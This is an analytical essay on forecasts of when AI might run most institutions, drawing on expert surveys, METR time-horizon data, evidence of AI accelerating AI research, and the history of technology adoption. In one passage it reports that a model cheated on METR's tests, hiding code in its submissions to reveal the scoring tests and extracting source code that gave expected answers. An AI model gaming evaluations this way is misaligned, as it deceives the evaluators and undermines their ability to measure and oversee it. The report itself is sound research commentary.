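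The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has found that experts underestimated AI progress over longer periods. In 2022 it ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* scored their forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters did equally well overall and clearly beat members of the public. But both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. That contrast is evidence against forecasters being too excited about, or too wary of, every new technology.

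The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published these forecasts, one model had already scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

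The five-year forecast failed within weeks, but only because of a few programming problems. As a reader pointed out under the article, the test had only 15. Earlier models had each solved one, but not the same one, and together they had solved three. The new model solved five.

In a survey in the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that the time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, the research group that measures time horizons reported a time horizon of just over three hours for a new model.

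### What forecasters say now

LEAP's survey of April and May 2026 asked about AGI, which it defined as a system on sale that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than nine in ten professionals did in 2025. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as a person costs to employ. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

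It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they consider only 80% likely. Multiplying gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. The median expert also gives a 25% chance by 2039 under the same assumption, which works out at about 20% overall. The chance by the end of 2036 would be lower still. (These are approximations, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

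The *AI 2027* team mostly forecasts an earlier milestone, the automated coder. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The team had moved its dates later during 2025, as had forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. The team then moved its dates earlier again because coding agents had improved faster than it expected.

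Their next update moved the dates slightly earlier again. A third author, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The project's mathematical model had given 70% and nearly 90%, but he thought it was overconfident.

| Who, and when | What they forecast | Median | Assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
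| LEAP superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 | The same |
| 2,778 AI researchers, late 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| The same researchers | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 | The same |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Not clearly stated |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Not clearly stated |

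The 2023 figures, the oldest in the table, come from a survey by the research group AI Impacts. The researchers it surveyed answered before most of the progress on AI agents.

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 arises because the forecasts are about different events. An AI could replace every programmer at one company without being able to run a tax office or negotiate a merger. *AI 2027* predicts that these broader abilities would follow quickly because automated coders would speed up AI research. In early 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about a year after full automation of coding, and Lifland expected it about two years after. LEAP's experts evidently either don't expect such a quick transition or expect the automated coder much later.

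The authors have also changed their assumptions. In mid-2026 they admitted that they had never been clear about whether their forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down. They now forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. This is useful for planning, but if there is any real chance of a deliberate slowdown, their dates are too early as predictions of what will happen.

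Wording can matter even more than the choice of experts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers. The median forecast was 45 years when the question was about machines outperforming people at every task, but 120 years when it was about every job, though the two questions were logically equivalent. Perhaps people imagine a list of tasks in one case and a working surgeon in the other. The 69-year gap in the 2023 survey suggests that wording still affects the answers. People can therefore support a claim that experts expect AI soon, or that they don't, by choosing which figure to quote.

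Survey results also depend on who answers. In another survey that Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, two groups of AI and robotics experts gave medians of 2065 and 2061, while readers of an article about a poker-playing program gave 2039. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also surveyed 164 people at three AI conferences in 2018, and those attending a conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates than the others. These attendees may know more about the question, but they may also have chosen the subject because they already thought success was near.

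### Forecasts about work and institutions

We can infer little about who will run a ministry from a predicted date for AGI, so forecasts about work and organisations are more relevant to the strong forecast. According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. A worker who asks a chatbot to improve an email counts as assisted, so AI could assist with all work hours without making any binding decisions.

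LEAP has also asked when at least three companies with no more than five full-time employees will each be worth $10 billion. The median expert gives even odds of this happening by the end of 2032, and the superforecasters by the end of 2033. Such a company would need AI to do most of the work that employees would otherwise do. Its few owners could still set the budget and approve every contract, so the forecast supports the idea that AI will do assigned work on a large scale, but it is only weak evidence for orchestration.

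The panel rates AI's wider effects on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In spring 2026 experts gave AI, on average, a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Among those who had also answered nine months earlier, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

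These answers are hard to reconcile with the AGI dates. Experts see a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, but only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference comes from comparing an average with a median, since a few very confident people can raise an average. Some panelists may think AI could transform society while still falling short of the strict definition of AGI in a few occupations. They may also not have checked whether their answers were consistent.

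An earlier LEAP question shows how easily such figures can be misinterpreted. The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would then choose each as the best match. The median answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% probability, then corrected it after a reader objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The difference is large, because someone who is sure that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" sees almost no chance that a majority will.

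A forum post titled *A major flaw* (2025) adds that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. Anyone who expected less than that by 2030 had no suitable option. The three-way split therefore can't show how many experts expected only modest progress.

LEAP's later political questions, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, cover democratic backsliding in large economies and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. These questions are closer to the subject of institutional power, but neither outcome would show that AI runs a society. A country could slide into authoritarian rule with people firmly in charge, and a government that blocked a model would be showing that it still had control.

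### How much weight a track record can carry

The number of correct forecasts is a poor measure of skill unless we know how hard the forecasts were. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Someone who predicted each year that OpenAI would release another model would have had a higher share of hits, because that was easy to predict.

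Forecasts can be tested more fairly when they are given as probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Over many questions, people score better if they are confident only when they should be. But the claim that AI will run most of society by 2036 can be scored only once, after the outcome is known, so the score can't help anyone decide beforehand whether to believe it.

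Even a long list of forecasting questions may amount to only a few separate tests. In 2025, progress in programming, cybersecurity and computer use all depended on whether the same new training methods kept working. A forecaster who was right about that would have looked accurate on all three.

Sceptics have track records as well. Carlini, a computer scientist who studied language models from about 2018, admits that until 2021 he thought of them as toys with no practical use. He now thinks that within three to five years they might outperform experts at most intellectual work, or might just be cheaper and somewhat better. He asks people who believe in a fundamental limit to name in advance an achievement that would change their minds. The limits he would once have named have since been passed. (He wrote this a week before joining Anthropic.)

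The median expert on LEAP's panel expects AGI, as LEAP defines it, in 2050. For it to arrive by the end of 2036, progress would have to be a little over twice as fast as that expert expects. The panel's errors on programming tests were larger than that, so its 2050 date is weak evidence against AGI within ten years. It is still evidence, because a test of 15 problems is much easier to master than every non-physical occupation, and the last few occupations could take a long time.

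On *AI 2027*'s timeline, ordinary delay makes little difference to whether AI will run most of society by 2036. If progress went at a quarter of the scenario's pace, the 20-month milestone would take 80 months and arrive in December 2031. To show that the forecast fails for this decade, critics need a better reason than the usual delays. They could argue that automated coding will not lead quickly to other abilities, or that institutions won't hand over their decisions even when AI can make them.

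The record on that last point is thin, but it favours the critics. *AI 2027* and Epoch AI's respondents both overestimated public concern, and *AI 2027* also expected a faster Chinese response than occurred. Neither result shows how a board or a legislature would treat a very capable AI. But people who were good at predicting test scores have been noticeably worse at predicting how the rest of society would respond, and the strong forecast depends on both kinds of prediction.

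## Extrapolation from AI capabilities: the case for a decade or less

People who expect AI to run institutions within ten years usually begin by pointing to how quickly AI systems have become able to complete longer tasks. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. Between early 2023 and spring 2026, the horizon at 50% success grew from a few minutes to at least 16 hours.

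### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times (a few very slow attempts affect this less than an ordinary average). Each model attempts every task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

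Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to this decline. Suppose a model's 50% horizon is 16 hours and its 80% horizon is 4 hours. On this type of curve, its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. They are 4 to 1 at 4 hours, 2 to 1 at 8, 1 to 1 at 16 and 1 to 2 at 32. The curve reaches 99% success only for tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

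The 16 hours in a 16-hour horizon are the time the task would take a person, and agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

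| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

That is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months. The first four values come from METR's January 2026 table. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, presumably because few tasks are that long.

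The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its task collection in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

Cheating has made newer models harder to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated.

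### Extending the line to a working year

A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, roughly seven doublings from a 16-hour horizon. Starting from 16 hours in May 2026, AI would reach a 2,000-hour horizon in September 2028 if each doubling took four months, which is close to the recent rate. At seven months per doubling, the average METR first reported for 2019 to 2025, it would get there in June 2030.

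Both dates are for a 50% success rate, which is too low for most jobs. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was only three to four hours. METR's tasks also suit newcomers, because they need little knowledge of a particular company or project. Someone who already knows the work can be much faster than a newcomer, perhaps up to ten times. Setting a harder target can allow for these limitations.

| What AI has to do | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
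| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete a 2,000-hour task half the time | 7 | September 2028 | June 2030 |
| Complete it 80% of the time | 9 | May 2029 | August 2031 |
| Complete it 99% of the time | 13.6 | November 2030 | April 2034 |
| Match a year's work by experienced staff, who are ten times faster, 99% of the time | 16.9 | January 2032 | March 2036 |

These dates assume that the curve keeps its shape, which nobody has tested on tasks this long. If the real horizon is ten times shorter, reaching the same length takes another three and a third doublings, or between one and two years. That delay isn't enough to push the date beyond 2036, so sceptics need to show that growth will slow down or that the trend doesn't apply to the work of running institutions.

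There is some evidence that METR's results don't apply to most jobs. METR found similar exponential trends in other subjects, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A computer can score METR's tasks automatically, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no clear measure of success. Agents did worse on METR's messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

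A 2,000-hour task is also different from a year's work. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. A payroll clerk's year is mostly short tasks, and a model with a one-day horizon might manage nearly all of them. For this kind of job, the dates in the table may be too late.

A hospital manager also does many short tasks, but they depend on one another. If she freezes hiring in March, waiting lists may grow in October. Errors compound as they do over an agent's long tasks. If each of twenty linked steps has a 95% chance of success, all twenty succeed only about 36% of the time, or about 60% if someone catches and repairs half of the errors. Human managers make mistakes too, and hospitals check and correct their work, so how well AI notices its own errors may matter more than how many it makes.

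### Whether language models are reaching a plateau

In early 2025 some close observers of language models expected progress towards general ability to slow. They argued that training on more text was giving smaller gains. GPT-4.5, for example, was much larger than GPT-4 but seemed only subtly better. Developers were relying more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This works well when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. The sceptics expected little of the improvement to carry over to other work. They thought human-level AI would need new ideas, which might take five to fifteen years.

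Their view looked reasonable that summer. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that there had been fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. Instead, horizons were growing about 50% faster than their historical rate, without very large jumps. METR's estimates passed eight hours about six months later.

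OpenAI's own figures give some support to the claim about training on text. OpenAI tracks pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, with log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Assuming natural logarithms, a score of 0.91 means the model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 40%, and 0.69 means about 50%.

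The AI commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score then barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Pretraining at OpenAI had stalled for a long time. But time horizons grew enormously over the same years, because developers found better ways to train models after pretraining and taught them to reason at length before answering. Pretraining started improving again with GPT-5.3, and by GPT-6.2 the gain was large. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the perplexity curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small set of text.

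Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says that a model with a score of about 0.76 began answering long-standing open questions in mathematics after an upgrade, and that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This complicates both sides' arguments, because scores can keep following a smooth curve without indicating when AI will be able to manage a budget.

The sceptics' claim about checkable work has held up better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newest measurements. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker when a task required judgment. METR asked models to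 design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

So the predicted plateau has not arrived, but AI does better on checkable work than on work that requires judgment. This gap matters a great deal for institutions. Tests show immediately whether a program works as specified, but a ministry may not learn for years whether a reform was wise, and even then people may disagree, so reinforcement learning has much less feedback to train on.

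Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, goes further and argues that language models will never lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks they can't plan reliably because they learn mainly from descriptions of the world and lack a good internal model of how it behaves. He has also argued that errors compound as a model produces longer outputs. Agents that run for hours and correct their own programs are strong evidence against a simple version of this argument. His point about the physical world is harder to dismiss, and it is a reason to expect AI to run offices before it runs farms and building sites.

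### The reasoning of AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect progress to speed up, because AI can help with AI research. Their scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds the world's largest data centres and uses its own AI agents for research. Better agents write code and run experiments faster, so the next, more capable agents arrive sooner and speed up the research further. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

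Progress may not keep accelerating even if AI speeds up research, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose one doubling of AI's abilities makes research 30% faster, but the next doubling requires 17% more research. The next doubling then takes 90% as long as the previous one (1.17/1.3). If research becomes only 20% faster and the next doubling requires 32% more research, that doubling takes 10% longer than the previous one.

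If the first doubling takes four months and the rate stays constant, seven doublings take 28 months, which would put a 2,000-hour horizon in September 2028. They take 21 months (February 2028) if each is 10% shorter than the one before, and 38 months (July 2029) if each is 10% longer. These differences are small over a decade. But if the doublings keep getting 10% shorter, even an infinite number of them would fit into 40 months. In practice, a shortage of chips, electricity or something else would limit progress, but AI could improve enormously before then. Forecasts of superintelligence in the next few years depend on this kind of acceleration, whereas a forecast of a 2,000-hour horizon before 2036 doesn't.

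The slow parts of research can also limit its overall speed. If AI did half of a laboratory's work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. Training runs take weeks, people have to decide which results to believe, and experiments compete for a limited number of chips. Defenders of *AI 2027* can answer that AI will gradually help with these too, by choosing better experiments or getting the same result with less computing power.

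### What happened at Anthropic

The best outside evidence of acceleration so far comes from METR, whose researchers spent 11 weeks in 2026 at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They examined training data, test scores and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

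METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it had lasted. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and called that number very uncertain.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The two figures could still be compatible. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would go about twice as fast.

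Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said could help other developers. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the assessment "is missing too much". According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also thought the index could understate future progress, since AI may soon take over more of the research.

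The case for acceleration depends heavily on three models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos Preview with no other change in the rate.

Ramez Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff.

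The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI, against the 14 a year that Epoch AI estimates for the whole field since late 2024. That is only 17% faster. By Naam's rule of thumb, five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so the time horizon would double every 3.7 months at OpenAI's rate and every 4.3 months at Epoch AI's. If AI had roughly doubled the speed of research everywhere, OpenAI's figure should probably be higher.

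METR's findings still persuaded many people to expect faster progress. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Kokotajlo now says an intelligence explosion seems likely in 2027 "after all". Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research that year below 50%. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

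### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published more about its agents' daily work than Anthropic has. The November instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help. Their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

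Naam thinks these figures undermine the usual extrapolation. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (even after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools) and nine minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the 80% horizon on real tasks is also growing much more slowly than METR's.

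OpenAI's four percentages suggest why people can disagree about the same data. If they follow the type of curve METR uses, and tasks cluster around the middle of each range, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. But the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because agents became much better at long tasks but remained almost as unreliable on short ones.

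At that pace, the 80% horizon would double every 19 months and reach 2,000 hours around 2047. This estimate is uncertain, because 16 minutes is far outside the ranges that OpenAI reported, and researchers may have given better agents harder work. But the difference between 2029 and 2047 depends almost entirely on whether AI's reliability improves as fast as the length of the tasks it can do. For binding decisions, the 80% horizon matters more than the 50% one, and people would probably want reliability well above 80%.

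Researchers at OpenAI still value the agents highly. In a survey, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. But they also found that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took a lot of effort to correct, as TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports.

### What even very capable AI would have to wait for

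*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) starts from the point that capability trends are supposed to reach, which Dario Amodei calls "powerful AI". This AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do from a computer, including ordering materials and directing people, and it could work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has an interest in the forecast, thought this AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, and asked what would happen in the five to ten years afterwards.

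Amodei doesn't expect such AI to transform everything at once, because he thinks several obstacles will hold it back heavily at first. Cells divide at their own pace, machines take time to move, and some questions can't be answered without new data. Some systems are too chaotic for anyone to predict very far ahead, and physical laws set absolute limits. People also impose limits through laws, habits and refusal to change. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by designing faster experiments.

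Institutions have delays of this kind too. A school can't tell how well a new curriculum works until pupils have spent a year or more on it, and thinking a hundred times faster doesn't shorten the school year. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2027, Amodei's five to ten years would end between late 2032 and late 2037. Even on this optimistic account, the time the world takes to respond could use up most of the decade.

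A 2,000-hour horizon in 2030 would make it much harder to argue that AI can't do most office work. Boards, courts and legislatures would then have about six years left to hand over decisions, and METR's measurements provide no evidence about whether they would.

Current models are not yet good enough even at assigned work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

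The AI companies are probably the best place to look for early signs of orchestration. They get the newest models first, their staff know how to use them, and they can reorganise research without waiting for a legislature. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. METR found that researchers at Anthropic used AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

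## The history of technology adoption: the case for several decades

A technology can work well for decades before the institutions that use it change much. Most of the benefit usually depends on changes such as new buildings, trained staff, revised laws and a different division of work, which people have to agree on and pay for. This pattern is the historical basis for the view that AI will take decades to spread.

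### Electric motors in American factories

The standard example comes from the Stanford economic historian Paul David. In the late 1980s, economists were trying to explain why productivity, or output per hour of work, was growing slowly even though companies had spent so much on computers. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) compared computers with dynamos, the machines that generate electricity. He remarked that in 1900 people could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

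| Year | Electricity | Same point for AI, if ChatGPT's release matches the first stations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1881 | Generating stations operate in London and New York | 2022 |
| 1899 | 3% of American homes have electric light (8% in towns), and electric motors supply under 5% of factories' mechanical power | 2040 |
| About 1920 | Motors supply about half of factories' mechanical power | 2061 |
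| 1920s | Large productivity gains appear in manufacturing | 2060s |

By this clock, 2036 corresponds to 1895. If the clock for AI starts in 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, 2036 still corresponds only to 1905.

The delay came mostly from how factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to every machine. According to History News Network, owners therefore built their factories with many floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor. They kept the shafts, belts and building, and saved little.

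The large savings came when owners gave each machine its own small electric motor. They could then put machines wherever the work required, usually in sequence on a single floor, and switch off the idle ones. But this required a new building, and managers had to learn by experiment how to run it. They also had to change how they hired and trained people, because workers had more control over their own machines.

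An owner with a sound old factory could have good reason to delay electrifying. Suppose a new electric factory would save $10,000 a year but cost $200,000 to build, and the bank charged 8% interest. The interest alone would be $16,000 a year, so building would lose money. If the old factory later needed $120,000 of repairs, the new one would cost only $80,000 more than keeping the old one. The extra interest would be $6,400 a year, so building would make sense. Owners who reasoned like this would electrify slowly, as their buildings wore out, even if they all understood the technology perfectly.

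David didn't claim that computers would repeat these dates, and in a longer version of the argument he warned that the analogy would have many limitations if people took it very literally (David 1989). One limitation that matters a lot for the strong forecast is that the forty years were how long motors took to make factories more productive, and the owners were still in charge at the end.

### How long technologies take to reach countries

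A single technology in a single country is weak evidence for a forecast. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

The method starts with a curve of each country's use of a technology over time. These curves have roughly the same shape everywhere, so one country's curve can be shifted onto another's. Suppose telephones reach one country in 1880 and another in 1920. The second country's curve lies 40 years to the right, which is the difference in their adoption lags. If the second country also has fewer telephones at the same stage, its curve lies lower, and the vertical distance measures how much less intensively it uses the technology.

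*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) covers 25 technologies in 139 countries. Over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrived but fell further behind in how much they used them. A later study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, added newer digital and energy technologies. The average adoption lag was 41 years, and developing economies used the technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones.

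These averages are easy to misuse. The 45-year lag is the average delay before a technology arrives in a country, and it includes many poor countries that waited longest. It doesn't measure how long a rich country needs to reorganise its ministries. By this measure AI has almost no lag, because people in most countries could use ChatGPT soon after its release. For a forecast about who runs institutions, it is more relevant to measure how intensively a technology is used, and early arrival doesn't guarantee intensive use.

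The cross-country data also suggest how long other countries might take to catch up with a leading one. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that gaps in use between countries closed by about 4% a year on average. At that rate, a country would close only about a third of its gap with the leaders in ten years. The gaps closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones, so countries might catch up faster in using AI.

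### The productivity J-curve

Besides slow reorganisation, another explanation of the computer puzzle is that official statistics miss much of the work of reorganising. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a day. If it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around new software, recorded output falls to 90 units and measured productivity falls by 10%. Those ten people are still doing valuable work, creating new procedures and training colleagues, but the national accounts mostly leave it out.

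Once the redesign is finished, all 100 are back in ordinary production, and each produces 1.2 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, from 0.9 to 1.2, although the company is only 20% more productive than when it started. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, in the shape of a J.

In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) modelled this effect mathematically for the United States. They estimated that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital together) was 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017, after allowing for the hidden investment that goes with computers and software. In the 2018 version of the paper, they estimated a gap of 11.3% at the end of 2004 and found that AI's own effect was still small but growing.

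The correction therefore adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth from 2004 to 2017. That seems too little to explain why growth slowed in so many rich countries. Syverson (2022) showed in slides that 27 of 32 developed economies slowed down after 2004. In Australia, growth in output per hour fell from 2.2% a year to 1.2%.

If the J-curve is right, weak productivity growth in AI's early years is poor evidence that AI is failing. But the model assumes that companies spend years on expensive reorganisation, and that reorganisation is the main reason to expect a delay. Growth would also be weak if companies had bought something useless, so direct evidence of what they are doing is needed to tell whether they are preparing for a boom.

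### AI as Normal Technology

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect enormous changes, but over decades. They divide the path from a laboratory result to a changed society into four stages. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, and progress at one stage doesn't remove the limits at the next.

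| Stage | Example from software | What limits its speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Language models get better at writing code | Computing costs, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Applications | Developers turn a model into a coding agent | Unreliability, costly mistakes, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn which jobs to give the agent | Habits and the time it takes to learn |
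| Adaptation | Companies reorganise, perhaps making separate software for each team | Laws, company structures, and changes that many people must agree on |

Self-driving cars illustrate the limits on how fast applications can be developed. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a practice game does no harm. Developers of self-driving cars went through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and improving the software, but it took them over two decades. They could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed.

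Hospitals had a different problem with a tool from the health-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect an infection, so its predictions were partly based on what the doctor already thought.

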